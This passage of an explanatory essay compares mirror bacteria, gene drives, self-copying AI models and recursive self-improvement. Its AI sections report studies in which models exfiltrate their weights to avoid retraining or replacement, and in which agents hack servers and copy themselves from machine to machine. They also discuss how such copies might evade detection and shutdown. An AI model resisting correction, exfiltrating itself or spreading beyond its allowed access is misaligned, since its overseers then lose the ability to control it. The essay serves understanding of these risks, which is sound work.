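No mirror bacteria exist, so all this evidence comes from isolated mirror molecules and comparisons with other diseases. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the 2024 warning.

Zhu (2025), who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, questioned the immune argument. A bacterium also contains complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins or DNA. A whole mirror cell might therefore provoke a stronger immune reaction than isolated mirror proteins do. Zhu also suggested that mirror organisms might always have existed in nature. Nobody has found any, but if they do exist, they have evidently not overrun the biosphere.

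The main ecological objection concerns food. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) uses population models of competition, metabolism and food webs to assess whether mirror organisms could invade. According to Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?*, new modelling suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. This would matter a great deal if it held everywhere, but the argument is most persuasive for mirror bacteria that can barely use the sugars they compete for, and less so for mirror microbes that live on carbon dioxide. A poor competitor can also persist if hardly anything kills it, and a mirror bacterium that is outcompeted in soil could still multiply inside an animal that cannot fight it.

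The objections make the worst outcome less likely, but not unlikely enough to ignore. They have even less bearing on whether anyone could reverse a successful invasion. Clean-up crews could treat a greenhouse or a hospital but not the world's soil and oceans. Engineered viruses or predators would kill many mirror bacteria, but a predator that eats only one kind of prey begins to starve when that prey becomes rare, so some of the prey usually survives. Natural predators might evolve the ability to digest mirror cells, but they would gain little from it until such cells were already common. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) likewise concluded that the harm could be irreversible.

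As a safeguard, scientists could make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, as in the "vitamin" design for nanomachines. But bacteria evolve, unlike a machine with no tendency to vary, and a mutant might escape the dependence. Another laboratory could also leave the safeguard out. Adamala and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment.

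A mirror bacterium is still well beyond current science. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly folded and assembled. No one has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Two of the scientists behind the 2024 warning estimated in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives the same range. Zhu thinks too little is known to justify halting basic research, and that the time to reconsider is when someone first builds an ordinary cell from parts, since a mirror version would be much harder to make.

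### Gene drives

A gene drive is a far simpler replicator. Like the virus T4, it carries little more than its own description and relies on a host cell for the rest. Animals have two copies of most chromosomes and pass one of each pair to each offspring, so a gene on only one copy normally reaches half of the offspring. The most common engineered drive makes an enzyme that cuts the partner chromosome at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

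Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria, either by spreading a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite or by making female mosquitoes infertile. A drive does not create extra mosquitoes. What grows is its share of the population's chromosomes. If the copying step succeeds with probability c, and carriers leave a fraction s fewer offspring than other animals, the share of a rare drive grows each generation by a factor of

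(1 + c)(1 − s).

The drive spreads if this factor is above 1, which can happen even if the drive harms its carriers. With 90% successful copying and a 10% loss of offspring, the factor is 1.71 and the drive doubles its share every 1.3 generations. If the animals mated at random, a drive that always copied itself and did no harm would go from 0.1% of chromosomes to 98% in 12 generations, which is less than a year for many mosquitoes.

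Something similar has happened in nature. In the mid-twentieth century, a piece of DNA called the P element, which copies itself to new places in the genome, spread through wild fruit flies around the world within a few decades.

Resistance is the main obstacle to gene drives. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can change the sequence so that the enzyme no longer recognises it. That chromosome and the copies that the animal's descendants inherit are then immune to the drive. Some researchers expected such resistance to stop drives from spreading far in the wild.

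In 2018 Charleston Noble and colleagues tested this expectation in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, using mathematical models based on data from existing drives. They found that resistance would keep a drive from reaching every animal in a large population but would often not stop it from spreading widely. Even the least effective drives reported by then were likely to invade a population after the release of a small number of animals, and then to invade other populations linked to it by only a few migrants. A drive released in a field trial on an island might therefore spread beyond the island.

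A simple case shows why resistance comes too late to stop a drive from spreading. Suppose a harmless drive copies itself in only half of its attempts, and every failure creates a resistant chromosome. While the drive is rare, almost all the chromosomes it meets are still vulnerable, so its share grows by half each generation. By the time no vulnerable chromosomes remain, about half carry the drive and half are resistant, so about three-quarters of the animals have at least one copy of the drive. If the drive does some harm, resistant animals gradually replace the carriers, but only after it has spread.

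Noble and colleagues modelled drives that alter a population. Resistance is a bigger problem for drives meant to destroy a population, because a resistant animal then leaves far more offspring than its neighbours. In the same year, Kyros Kyrou and colleagues reported a drive aimed at a gene that mosquitoes can hardly change without losing fertility. The drive wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and no resistance spread. However, a cage holds only hundreds of mosquitoes, and a rare resistant mutation is much more likely to arise among the billions in the wild.

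Self-limiting designs are meant to keep the drive local. A split drive puts the cutting enzyme on a different chromosome, where it is inherited normally. If the enzyme gene makes its carriers less fit, it becomes rarer over time, and the drive loses its advantage. A daisy-chain drive extends this to more elements. Each element helps only the next one spread, and nothing helps the first, so the elements disappear in order, starting with the first. Threshold drives spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, which is about half for some designs. A drive carried by a few escaped animals would therefore die out, and people could reverse a local release by adding enough ordinary animals. These designs require larger releases, which may need repeating, so they are less attractive for eliminating malaria across a continent.

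Reversing an unrestricted gene drive would be much harder. Carriers can look the same as unmodified animals, so crews could not pick them out. Researchers could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would leave its own engineered DNA behind and might miss some populations. The damage would still be limited, because a drive needs a species that reproduces sexually and can spread only where that species, or a close relative it breeds with, lives.

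### Speed, inputs and reversal

| | Doubling time | Special inputs | Reversing a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living nanomachines | Minutes in theory, then much longer as heat builds up | None for an omnivorous design | Possible only if defenders can destroy them faster than they copy |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown, probably longer than for ordinary bacteria | Food without handedness, which is widespread | Probably impossible once they are established |
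| Unrestricted gene drives | About one generation, so weeks for mosquitoes | Mates of the right species | Difficult, and the original genes might not return |

The fastest of the three is the furthest from existing, and the only one that works today is slow and confined to its host species. But doubling time is a poor guide to whether people could reverse a release. The Slammer worm doubled in seconds, yet its victims could still clean and patch their machines afterwards, because they knew where the copies were and the worm could not reinfect a patched machine.

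Mirror bacteria would offer neither advantage. Even if deaths cancelled most of their growth, so that they doubled only once a week, one cell would have a trillion descendants after 40 weeks. Together these would weigh about a gram and, if spread through the soil of a valley, would be almost impossible to find. Attendees at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) were still asking which existing or future tools could detect mirror molecules or cells.

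## AI models that copy themselves

Copying an AI model takes no chemistry, only a file transfer, and people do it every day. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself onto new machines and runs there without human help. To do that, it has to get through five stages:

1. It obtains the weights, which is easy for an open-weight model but hard for a closed one, whose developer guards the file.
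2. It obtains computing power, either by paying for it or by taking over other people's machines.
3. It installs a working copy, including the supporting software that lets the model act as an agent.
4. The copy persists, even though people may notice it, switch off the machine or stop paying the bill.
5. The copy repeats the process on another machine.

An agent must succeed at all five stages, so its overall success rate is the product of its success rates at each stage. If it succeeds at each stage 50% of the time, it completes all five in about 3% of attempts. At 80% per stage, the overall rate is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady improvement at each stage can therefore look like a sudden jump in overall success.

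*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability to replicate from its propensity to try. A capable model with no such propensity will spread only if a person tells it to. If a model tried to replicate but lacked the capability, its developers could study the failed attempts. Most experiments measure capability by instructing an agent to replicate and counting how often it succeeds.

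### The first measurements

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had crossed a "red line". They told agents based on two open-weight models to copy themselves, and the agents produced a second running copy in 50% of trials with Llama 3.1 and 90% with Qwen 2.5. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique that appeared a few weeks later, pointed to statistical gaps and a narrow definition of replication. The definition used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also requires a system to earn money and obtain its own computing power. The Fudan agents showed that they could copy themselves, but they did neither of these things, since the researchers had given them access to both the weights and the machine.

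Black, Stickland and colleagues tested the stages separately in *RepliBench* (2025), which they built at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. Black and colleagues gave the tasks to five leading models of the time. The results varied by stage:

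| Stage | What models could do | Where they struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy them out past simple security | |
| Obtain computing power | Start machines rented from cloud companies | Passing the identity checks that businesses require of new customers |
| Install and repeat | Write programs that spread themselves | |
| Persist | | Setting up copies that keep running reliably |

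The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the American company Anthropic, passed in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest variants counted. To pass, a model needed a better-than-even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is a low threshold, since a success rate of only 7% per attempt is enough if the attempts are independent. A model with that rate at each of five stages would complete all five without a failure less than once in half a million tries. A real agent could repeat a failed stage instead of starting again, but only if the failure had not exposed it. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the ability might soon emerge.

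According to the institute that Air and colleagues cite, success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In February 2026, however, the *International AI Safety Report* found that agents still failed at key steps. Nobody had yet shown a model breaking into a machine, copying itself there and having the copy do the same.

### Do models try without an order?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 agents without ordering any of them to replicate. The agents managed realistic computing services and could start more copies of themselves as part of the job. In one kind of task they had to share out a changing workload, and in another they faced a threat of termination. The researchers measured how often the agents made more copies than the work required, and more than half of the agents exceeded the researchers' threshold for unacceptable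 risk.

This is weak evidence of a drive to spread. The agents had permission to start copies, and starting too many is a natural mistake that human engineers also make when a service is overloaded. Still, surplus copies use up computing power regardless of why they were started.

Other researchers have provoked attempts that look more deliberate. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials when it had the opportunity, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In a study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that another model would replace them. Both groups designed their experiments to bring out this behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute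 reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to the end of 2025.

The tendency to self-replicate therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, and nothing suggests that today's models pursue replication persistently. But this offers little protection against people who want a model to spread, because they can tell it to copy itself in a single sentence. They would find it harder to give the model the ability to do so if it lacked it.

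### From one machine to the next

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported on more than 1,000 runs that combined the stages. In each run, the researchers told an agent on one machine to break into a second machine, copy a model there and start it. The run succeeded if the new copy answered a question.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
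|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

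The two highest figures for closed models each come from only 36 runs, so their margins of error are wide. The range is about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4, from the American company OpenAI. The rise since the earlier versions is still much too large to be chance.

Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse. It copied the weights across in 32 of those runs and started the copy in 26, but got an answer from it in only six. Opus 4.6 got an answer from 29 of the 34 copies it started. Most of the rise in success rate from 16% to 81% therefore came from the last step, getting a started copy to answer. Opus 4.6 has little room left to improve on this test, and only harder targets could show how much further the ability extends.

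The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Qwen was weaker than the models that installed it, and any further spread would have depended on its success rate. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to get its weights out of Anthropic, which the experiment did not include. The 81% is best read as a forecast of what open-weight models will achieve once they catch up, which is how Air and colleagues present it.

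The open-weight models copied themselves. In the most striking run, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a rented machine in Canada. The model, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights), copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy produced another in Finland, which produced another in India. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

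A single chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of runs succeeded at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. The researchers changed the target at each step, so the decline does not necessarily mean later copies were worse. In another variant, each agent had to launch its successor without help from the researchers' software, and only two of 32 runs produced a working copy. At a 6% success rate per attempt, a copy would need to try about 17 suitable targets to produce one successor on average, and more for the population to grow.

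These figures exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first step, none at the second and 78% at the third. A refusal ends a chain just as a technical failure does, and if refusals count as failures, the third step succeeded in only about 1% of runs. However, the refusals depended on the wording of the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

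Palisade made the task easy in other ways. The prompt named the target. Each target had one simple security flaw, planted by the researchers, and none of the layers of defence that a company would normally have. It also had enough disk space and powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with GPUs. They did not test whether an agent could find any.

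The experiment also avoided the obstacle that gave the *RepliBench* models the most trouble in obtaining computing power, because an agent that takes over machines does not need money or have to pass identity checks. But the owners may try to regain control of their machines, and the researchers did not test how long a copy could survive that.

### Cheap household devices

A replicator that needed expensive GPUs would have a small carrying capacity, and most of its hosts would be in data centres, where staff can shut them down. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examined whether a model could spread through household devices instead. They ran several separate tests, none of which produced a complete replicator.

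In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) describes how researchers ran an AI model on 15 Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet and cost about $55 each. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, was too large for the memory of any single box, so each box ran a piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 500-word page would take about half an hour.

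In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, tried to get a model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), it was installing a different small model, Llama3.1-8B, rather than copying itself. This shows that a small model can cope with unfamiliar hardware, which is one of the things a replicator would need to do.

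The closest test to a full demonstration used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent started on one of them and was instructed to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working AI model there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, but it is far too large to run on a TV box. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," and called the results an upper bound because the target machines required no password.

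Even a complete replicator would be slow on this hardware. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that setting up a new device would take 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with Gemma 4. These estimates fit Zhou and Freeman's expectation of a doubling time of days. If the doubling time were four days, one infected device would lead to a million in about 80 days. Each copy of Gemma 4 would need 15 devices, so a million devices could hold only about 67,000 copies.

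A smaller model is faster but less reliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the hobbyist Saxton (2026) ran a model with one billion parameters on a cheap computer with four gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as Gemma 4 on the TV boxes. Saxton told it to control three listed devices and refuse all other requests, but when asked to turn on a garage light that was not on the list, it issued the command. An agent that makes such mistakes would rarely complete a long series of steps on an unfamiliar machine.

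### Exact copies that still adapt

A model that spreads by copying its own file does not evolve, because every copy is exact, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Unlike mirror bacteria, a population of identical models could not lose a built-in safeguard through mutation.

Hintze also built language models that do evolve, on a very small scale. Each model memorised a short program that trained the next model to recite the same program. The program served as the description in von Neumann's scheme, and mistakes in the recitation were mutations. In the first experiment, which ran for three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 all carried fatal errors, much as Drexler expected of programs that change at random. When Hintze added text that the computer did not execute, harmless changes appeared in it and later generations inherited them.

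These models had about a million parameters and could only reproduce. Selection improved small models of this kind in other experiments, but a large model would have to teach its offspring almost everything it had learned. Hintze tested this with one of the smallest ordinary language models and found that each copy would take billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and would inherit only part of its parent's knowledge. Reproducing this way is currently infeasible for a large model.

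Exact copies of a model can improve over generations by leaving notes for later copies, which bacteria cannot do. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes about what had worked. Nolan reports that the success rate at setting up a model on a device then rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, although the weights stayed the same. Advice from a much stronger model, Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference, so practical details about the devices may have mattered more than general intelligence. Notes spread useful discoveries much faster than mutation and selection do, because a copy can pass on what it has learned during its own existence.

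Copies with identical weights share the same weaknesses. If defenders find an input that makes one copy refuse or break down, it has a good chance of working on the rest. An affected copy might leave notes that help later copies avoid the input, but only if it can still write them.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models were improving and estimated that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They added that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

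In early December 2026, the forecast had less than a month left to run, and some evidence supports it. In May, a model with 27 billion parameters, which is within the size limit, had already copied itself from machine to machine in Palisade's three-step chain. It did so on powerful GPU servers, where setting up a model is routine, rather than on an assortment of household devices. Models of the same size have also improved quickly. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor with the same number of parameters produced four in 31.

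Hintze's results from November are more mixed. Hintze tried to get 34 models to write a self-reproducing program like the one described above. Five of the nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of the seven mid-sized open-weight models, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. All 18 models that Hintze ran locally failed. Those had up to 30 billion parameters and were compressed to take less memory, as models running on cheap devices would most likely be. Writing such a program is a different task from spreading through a network, so this is only indirect evidence about the forecast.

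A small model could also match GLM-5.2's score and still be unable to get into the devices in a real home, because the forecast concerns a simplified test with open targets. Speed depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token, not only on its total size. The version of Gemma 4 on the TV boxes uses only about four billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. Qwen3.6-27B would probably run several times more slowly on the same boxes, so its doubling time might be weeks. Small models seem likely to reach the forecast level around the predicted date, but a working household replicator seems much less likely to follow immediately.

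### Could people stop the copies?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed Anthropic's warning. The researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had explicit orders to spread, and the target machines required no password. Nolan quotes Kurtzer as writing that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and reports his view that even then it had not shown what the headline suggested. Kurtzer is right that the tests provide little evidence about defended machines. But the researchers designed them to find out which parts of the process small models can already manage, and they could not have learned this if the first password had stopped the agents.

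A related objection is that a self-copying AI model is just a computer worm that can plan. Ordinary worms already spread through badly protected devices, and they do it far faster. In 2016 the Mirai worm infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of common passwords. If a device has no password, a few kilobytes of ordinary code can take it over in seconds, so using an AI model that needs two days for the same job is a disadvantage.

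A planner is useful to a worm when fixed instructions no longer work. A traditional worm attacks weaknesses that its author chose in advance, so patching those weaknesses stops it. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a prototype, built by researchers in an isolated virtual environment, that used a freely available model and did not depend on a single weakness. Each patch still reduces the number of targets for such a worm, but no single patch stops it.

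The sceptics' better argument is that defenders would probably notice a model copying itself. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Qwen3.5-122B and its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Hintze also expects the covert spread of a large model to be easy to detect, at least with current hardware and algorithms. The security experts worried more about human attackers who use AI than about models spreading across the internet on their own.

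Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move large models, and that the agents in their tests transferred the weights in several ways, which makes it harder to write a rule that detects such transfers. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to discover an intrusion. That comparison probably overstates the danger. The median covers all kinds of intruders, many of whom try to stay hidden, whereas a working copy of a large model keeps expensive GPUs busy, and the people who pay for them tend to notice when they slow down.

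A compressed model with nine billion parameters takes up about five gigabytes, no more than a high-definition film, and hardly anyone monitors what a household device such as a TV box sends or receives. Small models on these devices would therefore be harder to notice than large models on servers, but they would run more slowly. An attacker could get around the slow hardware by running the model on a few powerful machines and putting only a small program on all the others, but shutting down the powerful machines would then leave the rest without a model to plan their actions.

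Both Palisade and Anthropic emphasise that a self-copying model would have no central off switch. A company can stop serving a closed model that misbehaves, but once independent copies are running on many different people's machines, somebody has to disable every one. Some copies would still depend on a shared resource. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website, whose operators could have removed the file. In most runs, the agent copied the weights from the first machine, so the new copy had everything it needed.

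People have contained some diseases and ordinary worms without an off switch, so the lack of one does not by itself make a replicator uncontrollable. Defenders also have a better chance against a replicator that doubles in days than they had against Slammer, but only if somebody is looking for it. With a doubling time of four days, 1,000 infected devices become about 180,000 in a month. Internet providers could block some of the traffic between them, but the devices' owners would have to do most of the cleaning, and few of them would know anything was wrong. A wiped device can also be reinfected until its maker fixes the flaw, and makers of the cheapest devices often provide no updates.

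## AI that speeds up its own improvement

An AI model that copies its own file produces more of the same model. I. J. Good's argument of 1965 was about a machine that designs a better machine, which then designs one that is better still. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems that design and train better AI systems, which do the same in turn. An intelligence explosion, in Good's phrase, is a period in which this makes AI progress speed up sharply. Good thought that one would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. The argument has three premises:

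1. Machines can become better than people at designing machines.
2. Better designers can make designers that are better still.
3. The gains do not run out early.

AI systems already surpass people at parts of AI design. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and designing AI also includes deciding what to build.

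Thousands of specialists contributed to today's models, so a model would have to do more than outperform one engineer to produce a better successor. But if a model matched one good researcher, its developer could run as many copies as the available chips allowed and could apply any improvement to all of them at once. A company whose models did AI research better than its staff could very probably use them to build a somewhat better model.

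It is much less clear whether the gains run out early. Researchers in most fields make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This finding doesn't refute Good's argument, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Each doubling therefore needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If better chips had supplied the research effort, they would have supplied far more than the next doubling needed.

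### Returns to research

Economists use an equation from growth theory to weigh rising research effort against harder discoveries. For AI software, it is

(dA/dt)/A = c · E^λ · A^(−β).

A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A as a proportion of its current value. E is the research effort, and λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress only twice as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β sets how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

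While people do the research, E depends largely on how many of them companies can hire. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the amount of research the chips can do. E then rises in proportion to A, and with a new constant the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(λ−β).

The outcome depends on r = λ/β, the returns to research. This is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Small differences matter a great deal. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the equation gives these times:

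| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 42 months | 242 months |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within 93 months. No physical process can do that, so the equation must fail before then, but it does not show when. The times also depend on β. With β = 0.5, ten doublings take 90 months at r = 1.2 and 167 months at r = 0.8, both closer to the 120 months they would take under steady exponential growth.

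Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast the software in a field has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

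That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion. In the example with β = 1, ten doublings would take 14 months at the top of the range and 122 years at the bottom. The past data also come from years when computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from more chips. Davidson and Houlden still thought there was about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

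Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because switching from human to AI researchers would cause a jump in research effort. Suppose that r is 0.8, with β = 1 as before, and that automation suddenly multiplies effort by ten. Progress becomes 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast, so a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes less than two. Later doublings take longer, but the first ten together take only 38 months. Software would become 10,000 times as efficient before progress slowed to its old pace. Overseers could therefore be unable to keep up for several years, even though an r below 1 rules out endless acceleration.

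### Bottlenecks

The equation treats research effort, E, as a single quantity, but AI research requires both labour and computing power to test ideas. Suppose the two matter equally, so that E is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays the same, the effective value of λ is halved. An r of 1.2 then becomes 0.6, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

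The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and r returns to 1.2. This works as long as small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the leading ones, experiments will need more computing power as those models grow, which will offset some or all of the saving.

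Anthropic researchers gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They scored each solution by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

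Training time is another obstacle, because training a leading model from scratch takes months and the model cannot start work on its successor until it has been trained. At r = 1.2, the tenth doubling in the example takes only 3.4 months, so by then training time could limit the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software can shorten training. But if developers use a doubling of efficiency to train the next model in half the time, they cannot also use it to make that model more capable. They can also improve a finished model by training it further or giving it better tools. Training time would therefore slow an explosion, but would not necessarily prevent one.

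Some research tasks may resist automation. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, and no faster until AI took over more of it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). Anthropic expects code review to hold up development if Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

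The task most likely to resist automation is choosing what to work on. Anthropic suggests that this judgement might be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had made the better choice. It rated the AI's choice as better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

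This shows improvement, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than researchers, because the test includes only moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also easier than deciding which investigation deserves a year of work.

Physical limits must eventually end any intelligence explosion, but they might not end it before AI reaches superhuman intelligence. Every task requires some minimum amount of computation, and chips need electricity and factories. Nobody knows how far today's software is from its limits, but there is probably still a lot of room for improvement, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. An explosion in software alone would not have to wait for new chip factories, though more chips would speed it up.

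### How much of the research AI already does

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's codebase. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

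More code can also mean that people are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what would happen if every piece of code still needed as much planning, testing and other work as before. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, even infinitely fast coding could then only double their output. Since output rose eightfold, either AI speeds up the other work too, or much of the new code gets less thought or matters less. Some of the extra code is still useful. Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years, and that probably nobody would have made otherwise.

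In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed.

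According to OpenAI's published measurements, the agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Before June, they had worked less in total than the staff. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though this may be partly because the company's computing power had grown. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

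In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that AI agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

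An agent that succeeds at 46% of research tasks can save less than 46% of a researcher's time, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failure from the beginning. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves 6% of the researcher's time. At 46%, it saves 29%, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the success rate here increases the time saved almost fivefold, so agents that were hardly worth using in March could be a real help by October. The benefit also depends on how quickly people can tell a good result from a bad one.

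### Has AI progress itself become faster?

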